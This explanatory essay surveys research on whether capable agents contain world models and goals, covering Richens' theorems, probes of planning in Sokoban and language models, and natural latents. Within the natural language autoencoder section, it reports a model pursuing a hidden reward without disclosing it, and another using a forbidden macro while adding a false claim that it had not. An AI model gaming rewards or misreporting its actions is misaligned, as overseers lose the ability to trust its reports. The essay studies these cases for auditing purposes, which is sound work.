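Richens and colleagues later varied the goal and kept the environment fixed. Some such variation is essential, because a policy for one goal in one environment can contain too little information to determine a world model. In a maze with 16 squares and four possible moves, such a policy can consist of one move per square, which is 32 bits. A full account of where each move might lead requires up to 960 separate probabilities.

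The agent receives a goal made of sub-goals to achieve in order, such as "reach the door, then the cheese". A goal may also allow several alternative sequences, and the agent achieves it by completing any one of them. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of δ for goals up to depth n if its chance of achieving each one is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

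Take a mouse that tries to cross a patch of ice and succeeds with probability 0.75. A researcher wants to learn this number from the mouse's choices and offers it an either-or goal:

- press the red lever, then attempt the crossing 20 times and succeed at most k times, or
- press the blue lever, then attempt the crossing 20 times and succeed more than k times.

The mouse can't influence how often it slips, so its choice of lever is a bet. When k is 14, the chance of more than 14 successes is 62 per cent, so an optimal mouse presses the blue lever. When k is 15, the chance of at most 15 successes is 59 per cent, so it presses the red one. The switch at 15 gives an estimate of 15/20, or 0.75.

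The researcher can repeat this for every square, move and destination. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ of any transition probability P then satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each attempt uses two sub-goals, and pressing the lever adds one more, so 20 attempts make a goal of depth 41. With P = 0.75 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is √(0.375/36), or about 0.10. Making the goals four times as long roughly halves the bound. So even an agent that fails most of the time must have an accurate model if its failure rate stays the same on long enough goals.

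The bound is much weaker for rare events. With the same depth and failure rate, the estimated probability of a 1-in-1,000 transition could be off by seven times the true probability. The agent may have no information about such a transition, which matters if the rare event is an accident.

A second result covers agents that pursue only the immediate outcome of their next action. Even if such an agent is optimal, we can't infer useful bounds on the transition probabilities from its policy. To land on the right-hand side, a mouse needs to know only that stepping right is the better option, not how much better it is.

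Richens and colleagues tested their method for extracting a world model from an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents had learnt to handle. The method may therefore work on agents that do well only on average, at least in a small environment.

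### What the theorems assume

The two theorems make different demands on the agent and the observer.

| | Changing the world (2024) | Changing the goal (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent is told | Which intervention has taken place | Which goal to pursue |
| What the observer must know | The utility function | The goal, and the possible states and actions |
| Can the agent's actions change the world? | Not in any way that affects its utility | Yes |
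| Can parts of the world be hidden from the agent? | Yes | No |
| What the observer recovers | Causal graph and probabilities upstream of the utility | Probability of each next state after each action |

Telling the agent about the interventions weakens the theorem less than it seems to. Richens and Everitt argue that adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so anything an agent needs for the easier task it also needs for the harder one. The ban on chains of consequences is more restrictive. It allows the doctor's treatment, which affects the utility directly, but excludes the mouse, which has to change its position first, and nearly everything a robot does. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since proved a version without this restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. For agents that are given goals, *General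 Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the requirement that the agent see everything, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) develops selection theorems for decisions under uncertainty.

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent "contains" a world model, to use the word in the title of their 2025 paper, in the sense that somebody with unlimited access to its policy could calculate one. In the same sense, a complete multiplication table determines which numbers are prime without listing them. They say that the theorem does not establish that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. Nor does it follow that the model sits in one part of a network, or in a form that researchers could read. Calculating the model from behaviour also takes many questions. The 16-square maze has 1,024 combinations of square, move and destination,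 and trying all 21 values of k for each would take more than 21,000 questions.

The procedure also recovers a model of the environment as it really is, described in the researcher's variables, which may not be the agent's own. Someone auditing a delivery drone with a faulty map would rather know what the drone believes. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure reveals this if the agent acts competently according to its own model, but that result assumes the agent has a model instead of proving it.

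Neither theorem yields the agent's goal, because each takes it as given. Richens and colleagues present their result as completing a set of three derivations. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and their algorithm derives a world model from a policy and a goal. An auditor who has only the policy lacks both the world model and the goal. The algorithm also relies on the agent pursuing whatever goal it receives. If the mouse pressed levers to serve a goal of its own instead, its answers would no longer reliably show what it predicts about the ice.

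### Does acting like an agent require the parts of one?

Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, meaning a separate world model, goal, and search for actions that the model predicts will achieve the goal. Wentworth made the question better known with *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) and offered a bounty for progress on it. *Agent structure problem* describes the hoped-for answer, that agent-like behaviour probably does imply this architecture, as a "pre-formal conjecture". Alex Altair, who led a team on the problem in early 2024, argues in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* that researchers did not yet have even a conjecture, because they were still working out which objects the idea might be true of.

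Without further conditions, a capable agent need not contain a world model or a goal. A table that lists a strong move for every chess position acts like a chess-playing agent, but it has no separate representation of the rules or of checkmate, and it never searches. The two Richens theorems don't distinguish such a table from a planner. A table with an entry for every combination of goal and history would produce the same outputs as the planner, so an observer would extract the same world model from both.

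One reply is to limit the system's size. If a mouse sees one of ten possible pictures at each step and remembers 20 steps, it can have 10²⁰ histories, and a table would need an entry for each. A network with several million weights cannot store that many. Another reply is that a training run visits only a tiny fraction of those histories, so a system that does well in the others must rely on something more general than memory. If someone fills in the table using a chess engine, the engine has done the search. This agrees with the adaptation test, in which the table counted as an agent only when whoever compiled it was included.

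Both replies rule out the giant table but leave other designs possible. Here are three ways to build a mouse that always takes the shortest route to the cheese in a 16-square maze without ice.

| What the mouse stores | Size | How to send it somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| The best move from each square to the cheese | 16 entries | Rewrite most of the entries |
| The best move from each square to every possible target | 256 entries | Name a new target |
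| A map of where each move leads, and a procedure for searching it | 64 entries and the procedure | Name a new target |

Only the last mouse has a map that it searches. The mouse with 256 entries can also visit any series of targets in order, and it acts faster because it doesn't have to search. In a maze of 10,000 squares, however, it would need 100 million entries, while the map would need 40,000. A limit on size therefore favours the map increasingly as the world grows, but a limit on thinking time favours stored moves. A theorem about agent structure would have to account for the trade-off between these limits, and a real network may well combine both designs.

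The first mouse is the biggest problem for premise 4. It pursues the cheese as reliably as the others, but no entry in its table stands for cheese, so nobody can redirect it by changing one thing. A system that has to serve many different goals can save space by storing the current goal, the one somebody has just requested, separately from its knowledge of the world, as the other two mice do. But if the system also acquires a lasting goal of its own, such as reaching the cheese in every maze it trained in, that goal never varies during training, so the need to save space gives the system no reason to store it in one replaceable place. Moving the cheese around would force the mouse to recognise cheese, but a habit of heading for yellow things could be built into the way it processes pictures. So there is good reason to expect a broadly capable system to contain some kind of world model, but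 much less reason to expect it to contain a goal that can be separated from the rest of the system.

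## Evidence of goals and plans inside trained networks

The theorems don't settle whether a trained network has a separate goal, so researchers have to look inside particular networks. Most study activations, the lists of numbers a network computes while turning an input into an output. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, activations change with every input. A mouse's network will have different activations when the cheese is on the left than when it is on the right, and some pattern in them may represent where the mouse is heading. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to the activity of neurons, which is similarly hard to read.

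### What would count as finding a goal

Suppose a researcher claims that certain activations represent the mouse's goal. Three tests bear on the claim.

- Decoding: the researcher can tell from the activations where the mouse is heading, and does so better than somebody who sees only the maze.
- Errors: when the mouse goes wrong, the decoded content explains the mistake. If it walks into a dead end on the left, the activations should put the cheese there.
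- Intervention: if the researcher changes the activations so that they stand for another place, the mouse goes to that place.

The usual tool for decoding is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations for which they know the right answer and then test on new ones. A linear probe only multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. A more powerful probe may find more, but it may also compute part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. Any probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a language model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could probably predict the model's output many steps ahead, although counting requires no plan.

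Errors are more informative because they distinguish what the system represents from what is true. Intervening on the network is the most direct test, but it needs controls because damaging a network also changes its behaviour.

All three tests apply to beliefs and plans as well as to goals. When a mouse turns left, its activations may represent the cheese's location (a belief), the upcoming turn (a plan) and its goal, and a study can find one of these without the others.

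### A language model in a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues applied all three tests to GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. The model received a grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and the goal square, and chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

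In the decoding test, a probe received the model's activations from just before the model began to reason, along with the coordinates of one square, and predicted what was on that square. On 11 by 11 grids, a non-linear probe was right 75.7 per cent of the time and a linear probe 39.1 per cent. In the resulting map, the probe nearly always marked the goal square as the goal, but it also marked some neighbouring squares as the goal and missed many walls. Its best single guess at the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest grids.

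Arghal and colleagues take the gap between the probes as a sign that the model encodes the map non-linearly, but the comparison is weak evidence for this. A linear probe adds a contribution from the activations to a separate contribution from the coordinates, so the difference between its "goal" scores for any two squares is the same in every grid. The probe therefore could not track the goal's location from grid to grid, however simply the model encoded it. Training a separate linear probe for each square would have been a fairer comparison.

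In the error test, Arghal and colleagues checked whether the model's bad moves would have been good ones if the decoded map were accurate. At each step, they worked out the best moves on the real grid and on the decoded map. Averaged over the grid sizes, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were right on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded map. The results varied greatly with the density of walls.

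| Wall density | Moves right in the real grid | Moves right on the decoded map | Real errors that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. It is hard to say how much of the effect is chance, because a decoded map with missing walls often allows more than one best move, and a random wrong move could be one of them. A more serious difficulty is that the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did, by 86.9 per cent to 82.5 on average. If the model acted on the decoded map, that map should have been the better predictor. Depending on the size of the grid, 61 to 87 per cent of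 the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real one, so much of the disagreement probably comes from errors in the probe. When Arghal and colleagues allowed for imprecise decoding by considering several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps did better than the real grid, but each extra position also gives a move another chance to count as right.

A faulty map does not explain every error. In one set of grids, the model had to fetch a key to open a door, and always did so. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that the model had learnt from its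 training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that the prompt's instructions did not fully suppress this association.

Arghal and colleagues got their clearest result from an intervention test. They took pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, chosen so that no move was right in both. They then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. Patching a single layer, which is one stage of the network's computation, never changed the model's move in 456 runs. The move always changed when they patched every layer at once, either at the part of the text that contained the grid or just before the answer. But patching every layer at the grid's text is close to showing the model the other grid, and patching just before the answer may only replace a decision the model has already reached, so the test doesn't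 identify a part of the network that holds the goal.

Reasoning also changed what could be decoded from the model. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from about 75 to 60 per cent, while a probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. Before reasoning, the same kind of probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases. Random guessing would be right in 0.1 per cent of cases, though always guessing "straight on" would also beat that in a grid with long corridors.

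Even complete success would have had limited bearing on premise 2, because the prompt told the model where to go. The study tests whether the model keeps track of a goal it has just been given. The useless key is closer to a goal the model already had, and the probes did not test for it.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The evidence is much stronger for a smaller network with a simpler task. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 grid. The player can't pull, so one careless push may make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learnt the game by trial and error. Its designers gave it no world model or search procedure, but it had three layers that each ran three rounds of computation before every move.

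Bush and colleagues guessed that if the network planned, it would do so square by square. For each square, they trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes used only each layer's 32 activations for that square. They did far better than probes trained on the board itself, so the network was providing information that was not readily available from the board alone.

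Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The arrows changed as the network computed, and in some levels they first followed a blocked route, then switched to a longer one that worked. They could grow forward from a box, backward from a target, or in several places at once. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the arrows more accurately predicted what it did afterward. These examples are only partial evidence on the error test, because they illustrate the network correcting bad plans but don't measure how many failures a bad plan explains.

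For the intervention test, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size.

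| Layer | Agent takes the long route | With random patterns | Agent pushes the box the long way | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The rates varied widely among random patterns, so the baseline is rough, but the probes' patterns did better than it in every case. The decoded arrows also changed, which suggests that the agent had formed a new plan rather than taking another path by chance.

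Bush and colleagues could therefore read and rewrite the network's plans, but they did not find the goal those plans served. After every successful intervention, the agent still put the boxes on the targets. That aim is the same in every level, so it may exist only in the way the network builds its plans. The cheese's position in Mini and colleagues' mazes varies from maze to maze, so their network is a better place to look for a goal that somebody could replace.

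### Planning the end of a line

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but it may already represent a word that it will write later. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used probes to predict features of a model's whole response, such as its structure and content, and found that these features were easier to predict in larger models within a family. They interpreted the probes' success as evidence of planning.

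Hanna and Ameisen reject that inference and set two conditions for planning. A model plans forward if an internal representation of a word causes it to write that word later. It plans backward if the same representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to that word. For example, a model that is going to complete "Someone who handles financial records is …" with "accountant" must first write "an" and not "a", so its choice of article can reveal a plan.

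Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest chose "an" correctly more than 80 per cent of the time, and the two smallest always wrote "a". They split the models' activations into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one concept, and found features for the coming word, such as "accountant". Switching these off made the correct "an" less likely, and making them five times stronger raised its probability where the model had wrongly written "a". Strengthening random features didn't help. The features for the coming word had almost no effect on sentences that needed "a", the more common article, which a model can write by default.

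The same features help explain errors. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had far fewer planning features active when they failed to write "an" than when they succeeded. In a similar task, smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog". So the evidence meets all three tests for a plan one word long.

Longer plans were harder to find. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the rhyme for a couplet in advance and wrote the line to fit it. Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in Qwen-3. When they altered features for the sound of the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with a different rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. Without this change, the largest model rhymed correctly about 60 per cent of the time. The models planned forward to a rhyme but showed little sign of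 planning backward from it, since the words in the middle of the altered lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that information can be decodable from a network's activations even when the network makes little use of it. They studied how 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters, complete rhyming couplets. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe at the line break, before the second line had begun, predicted the coming rhyme better than a probe at the next token did. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet that had a different rhyme, such as "fear" instead of "fright". This changed the rhyme in 63 per cent of completions in Gemma-3-27B but had almost no effect in the other models. Changing the activations at the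 rhyming word itself usually changed the rhyme in all but the smallest models. Most of the models apparently relied on the end of the first line for the rhyme and did not use the information at the line break.

In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced the transfer from the rhyming word to the line break to five attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Patching these heads reproduced 90 per cent of the effect, but the exact percentage is uncertain because they used only five pairs of prompts. Model size alone can't explain the transfer, because Llama-3.1-70B is much larger and didn't show it.

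### Reading activations as text

Each of these studies began with a list of things to look for. An auditor often doesn't have one, since the most worrying goals may be ones that nobody has thought of. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that does not need a list. It uses two language models that start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short text. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to produce the original activation. If its attempt is ĥ, training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the two. The text is the only channel between them, so it has to carry information about h. They report the quality of the result as

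1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0 and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This training doesn't reward the text for being true or even readable, so the two models might have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for one by paraphrasing the texts and translating them into French, and reconstruction became only slightly less accurate.

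Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The texts mentioned Russian long before the model switched languages, even before anything in the prompt plausibly hinted at it. This led the auditors to suspect, and then find, training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. In another case, the auditors rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate method of tracing the computation supported this.

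One experiment comes close to meeting all three tests for something like a goal. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the texts decoded from its activations did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then replaced "reward" with "penalty" in those texts, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations at a single token. As predicted, the model gave odd numbers more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. The decoded content therefore accounts for the model's disobedience.

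The edit changed the model's representation of which numbers earn a reward. Like Højmark and colleagues' experiments on beliefs about graders, the result shows that a model responds to what it believes the reward to be, but does not show why. The setting was also artificial, and Opus 4.6's behaviour in it was sensitive to details of the prompt.

The same kind of edit worked less well on a poem. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 tended to end the next line with "rabbit", and the texts at the line break mentioned rabbits. Changing the rabbits to mice in those texts made the poem end in "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the results were garbled.

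The method's main weakness is that the verbaliser produces false claims about the model's input at a substantial rate, which did not fall during training. Claims about general themes and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than claims about specific details or claims that appeared only once. Researchers can check claims about the input against the input itself, but they cannot check claims about motives this way, and a language model that can tell from an activation what the text was about may also be able to invent a plausible motive. During training, another model, Claude Mythos Preview, used a macro that its instructions forbade and added a variable stating that it had used none. The verbaliser described this as a trick to mislead the grader. A reader could naturally draw the same conclusion from the code, so the verbaliser's description adds little evidence unless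 another method confirms it.

Even so, the method may help generate hypotheses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave it to AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. These agents found the root of the problem more effectively than agents with other tools, and could do so without seeing the training data that caused it.

### Goals without a common form

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such searches can succeed in general. They extend their objections from the mouse's behaviour to its internal mechanisms. Two systems may seek cheese in radically different ways, and even a single system may have several mechanisms for doing so. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. If it is common, a probe trained to detect cheese-seeking in one network may be useless in another.

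Rajcic and Søgaard tested this with up to 1,000 simple networks, each trained on one of two tasks. Both tasks were to separate two clusters of points, but the clusters differed between the tasks. They then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learnt. Neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance. They grant that the kind of probe might explain the result, but they think the deeper reason is that networks do not encode goals directly.

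The result doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Anyone can find out which task a network has learnt by giving it points from both tasks and seeing which it sorts correctly. The weights determine how it sorts them, so they contain the information, and the probes failed to extract it. One possible reason is that many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. In a network with one layer of ten hidden units, for instance, reordering the units along with their connections doesn't change any output. That gives more than 3.6 million arrangements, and a probe trained on at most 1,000 examples has little chance of learning to treat them as equivalent.

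Probes on activations avoid this problem when researchers train and use them on the same network. Bush and colleagues' probes only had to recognise one agent's plans in new levels, so how another agent might have encoded its plans didn't matter. The experiment on weights therefore doesn't undermine the Sokoban result or the studies of rhyme.

Multiple realisability matters to an auditor who wants one detector for many models. For example, Ma and Rui found that Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B both write couplets but rely on information at different places. The auditor could train a new probe for each model, but that requires examples in which the model is known to have the goal, and there are no such examples for a goal that nobody suspects.

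Some systems may not represent their goal at all. A 2024 study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues found neurons in mice that track how far the animal has progressed through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard infer from this that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. A researcher examining such a system might find representations of progress and plans, as in Sokoban, but none of the goal.

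Their last objection is that a goal may depend partly on the world outside the system. A mouse can search for cheese while registering only that it is looking for something yellow, and an astronaut travelling to the Evening Star is travelling to Venus even if she doesn't know they are the same. If everything yellow in the maze is cheese, a probe trained to find cheese will succeed by detecting yellow. An intervention might also seem to confirm the result, because altering the pattern the probe detects would redirect the mouse. The mistake would show only if the maze contained something yellow that wasn't cheese, such as a lemon. The probe can only return labels that the researcher has given it, and "cheese" may not be a category the mouse's network uses.

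## When two minds must share a concept

A probe can find cheese in a mouse's network only if something in the network corresponds to cheese, and good predictions do not guarantee that anything does. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the general problem famous in 1975. Two theories can agree on every possible observation and still describe quite different things behind those observations.

Suppose Alice and Bob are predicting flips of the same coin. Alice thinks the coin has an unknown fixed bias, and she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Bob thinks the flips come from an urn that starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". Each flip shows the marking on a ball drawn at random, and the ball then goes back into the urn with another of the same kind. After h heads in n flips, Alice calculates that the next flip will be heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2),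 and Bob gets the same answer by counting balls. Although Alice's model has no urn and Bob's has no fixed bias, they assign the same probability to every future sequence of flips, so no number of flips can show which of them is right.

Premise 3 requires humans to translate the concepts in which a network's goal is stated. People can usually translate each other's concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out nearly all the candidates for its meaning before they heard it. But this doesn't guarantee that humans can translate the concepts of a new kind of mind, and Wentworth and Lorell looked for conditions that would guarantee it.

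### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes abstraction as summarising the information from one part of the world that is relevant far away. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving. It can ignore the position of each hair, because noise soon washes out the hairs' effects. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide range of cognitive architectures converge on approximately the same ones.

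This combines several claims, any of which could be false while others are true. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) separates them roughly as follows.

| Part of the hypothesis | Claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | Small summaries of complicated systems exist and predict well | An engineer can treat a chip as a logical circuit and ignore its electrons |
| Universality | Most cognitive systems learn parts of the same small stock of abstractions | Nobody tracks the thermal motion of each atom in a gear |
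| Universality | The stock is roughly discrete | It includes a gear's speed and its temperature, but not arbitrary blends of the two |
| Universality | Any general-purpose system can learn any of these abstractions | Somebody who first sees snow as an adult soon has the concept |
| Universality | Humans and trained networks both use them | The chess program AlphaZero learnt some human chess concepts |
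| Redundancy | Natural abstractions are functions of information that many parts of a system carry | Any small patch of a gear reveals how fast it is turning |
| Redundancy | Most information is not like this | No distant patch reveals the velocity of one particular atom |

Premise 3 depends mainly on the universality claims. If systems drew on the same stock of natural abstractions but general-purpose systems could not learn all of it, an AI system might use some that no human understands. Whether human values are among the shared concepts is a separate question. The redundancy claims are an attempt to define the contents of this stock mathematically, which could fail even if the universality claims were true.

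Wentworth's "telephone theorem", for which Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote out a full proof, gives one reason to look for redundancy. It concerns a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before, like the players in a game of telephone. Information about the first variable can't increase along the chain or fall below zero, so it must level off. Whatever survives in the long run must therefore pass from link to link almost perfectly. Suppose each link copies two bits, one without error and the other with a 10 per cent chance of flipping it. After 20 links, the first bit is intact but only about 0.0001 bits of information remain about the second, so someone far away can use only the first.

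### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper reduces the question to two agents, Alice and Bob, and at least two observables, X₁ and X₂. The agents assign the same probabilities to the observables but may explain them with different latent variables, Λᴬ and Λᴮ. They may disagree about the rest of the world.

The first condition is mediation. A latent Λ mediates between the observables if it explains everything they have in common, so that they are independent once Λ is known:

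P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

Wentworth and Lorell require this of both agents, reasoning that anyone building such a model would normally want its latents to explain how the observables are connected.

The second condition is redundancy. A latent is redundant (a "redund", in their term) if each observable is enough to determine it:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk provides almost no information about the detailed state of another chunk some distance away.

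For an exact example, suppose the mouse finds two crumbs from the same block of cheese, which is equally likely to be cheddar or blue. Each crumb shows the kind of cheese, and its weight is independent of everything else.

| Latent | Mediates between the crumbs? | Can each crumb determine it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | No | Yes |
| The kind of cheese | Yes | Yes |
| The kind of cheese and the first crumb's weight | Yes | No |
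| The first crumb's weight | No | No |

Only the kind of cheese is a natural latent. The empty latent leaves out something the crumbs share, and the third latent includes something they don't.

### The theorem and its converse

Wentworth and Lorell's central result is that a mediator determines every redundant latent. This is because both observables carry the redundant latent, and the mediator accounts for everything they both carry.

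The proof for two observables is short. Let H(A | B) be the conditional entropy, the average number of bits somebody who knows B would still need to specify A. Suppose Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is redundant. Since X₁ determines Λ′, and X₁ is independent of X₂ given Λ, someone who already knows Λ learns nothing more about Λ′ from X₂. Therefore

H(Λ′ | Λ) = H(Λ′ | Λ, X₂) ≤ H(Λ′ | X₂) = 0

The inequality holds because extra knowledge never increases conditional entropy on average, and the last term is zero because X₂ determines Λ′.

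A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains its information, and also the largest redundant latent. Any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so they carry the same information.

The translatability theorem applies this to Alice and Bob. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever mediator he uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

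The result above gives one direction. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's mediator determines it. For example, if her latent is the kind of cheese and Bob's is the kind of cheese plus the weight of the first crumb, she can work out hers from his.

The converse holds because Bob could choose X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent. X₁ is a mediator because once X₁ is known, X₂ gives no further information about it. X₂ is a mediator for the same reason. So if Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob could choose, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. This is the redundancy condition, and Alice's latent satisfies mediation by assumption, so it is natural. If she had included the first crumb's weight in her concept, the guarantee would have failed when Bob chose X₂, which carries no information about that weight.

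Only one of the agents has to have a natural latent. A person could in principle check that "cheddar" satisfies the conditions and conclude, without inspecting the network's internals, that any model which makes the same predictions and explains the connection between the crumbs has that information in its latents. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes this as a tool for bridging the gap between a network's model and a human's. But the guarantee holds in only one direction. Bob's latent may contain a great deal that Alice has no concept for, and an auditor worried about a strange goal can use the theorem to judge whether humans could express it only if the network's concept is natural.

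### Two batches of a thousand flips

Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem is useful only if small errors in the conditions lead to small errors in the conclusion. Wentworth and Lorell measure all the errors in bits. If the mediator misses the mediation condition by ε₁ and the redundant latent misses the redundancy condition by ε₂, the mediator determines the redundant latent to within ε₁ + 2ε₂.

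Their worked example uses a coin like Alice's, with every bias equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which for a coin is the side that came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The coin's bias mediates exactly between the batches, because the flips are independent once the bias is known. The first batch's median is nearly redundant, since the second batch usually has the same median.

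The error comes from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips measure the bias to within about 0.03, so when the true bias is within 0.03 of one half, the second batch is little help in predicting the median of the first, and Carol still has roughly 1 bit of uncertainty about it. That happens for about 6 per cent of coins, which suggests an average error of about 0.06 bits; the exact calculation gives 0.058. By the theorem, the bias determines Carol's median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The inequality used in the proof gives a tighter bound of 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median without error.

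Bob's model also has a mediator, which is the urn's contents after the first 1,000 flips. Those contents record the number of heads, so they determine the first median exactly. The median therefore translates well into both models, even though Alice and Bob disagree about what produces the flips.

The strict definition excludes the bias itself, because the bias can have any number of decimal places and so no batch of flips determines it. A looser definition requires only that each batch give nearly all the evidence about the latent that the two batches give together. The bias meets this standard fairly well, since the first 1,000 flips provide about 4.4 bits of information about it and the next 1,000 add 0.5. But longer batches do not remove the half bit, because doubling the data always sharpens the estimate by the same factor.

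When Wentworth and Lorell posted *Natural Latents* online, they announced a proof that wherever an approximate latent of the looser kind exists, one of the strict kind does too. They then added that the proof had a fatal flaw. So the theorem with the clean guarantee covers strict latents, but some of the most intuitive examples may satisfy only the looser definition.

### Two detectors that usually agree

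An exact natural latent requires that some fact about X₁ always match some fact about X₂, and that nothing else connect them. Even rare exceptions to the match rule one out. Suppose a mouse has two cheese detectors that are each on half the time and agree 90 per cent of the time. All four combinations of readings can occur, so a latent that each detector determines on its own must have the same value in all four cases. That makes it a constant, and a constant can't explain why the detectors usually agree.

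The approximate latents are not very good either. A constant is perfectly redundant but misses mediation by 0.531 bits, the information that each reading carries about the other. The first detector's reading, used as the latent, mediates perfectly but misses redundancy by 0.469 bits, because the second detector sometimes gives the wrong answer. The second detector's reading has the same fault, with the detectors' roles swapped. If Alice used one of these readings as her latent and Bob used the other, neither could fully recover the other's latent.

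Yet the presence of cheese may be an obvious concept here. If cheese is present half the time, and each detector is independently right 94.7 per cent of the time, the two readings will agree 90 per cent of the time. The presence of cheese then mediates exactly between the readings. But a single reading leaves 0.30 bits of uncertainty about whether cheese is present, so the presence of cheese is a poor natural latent over two detectors.

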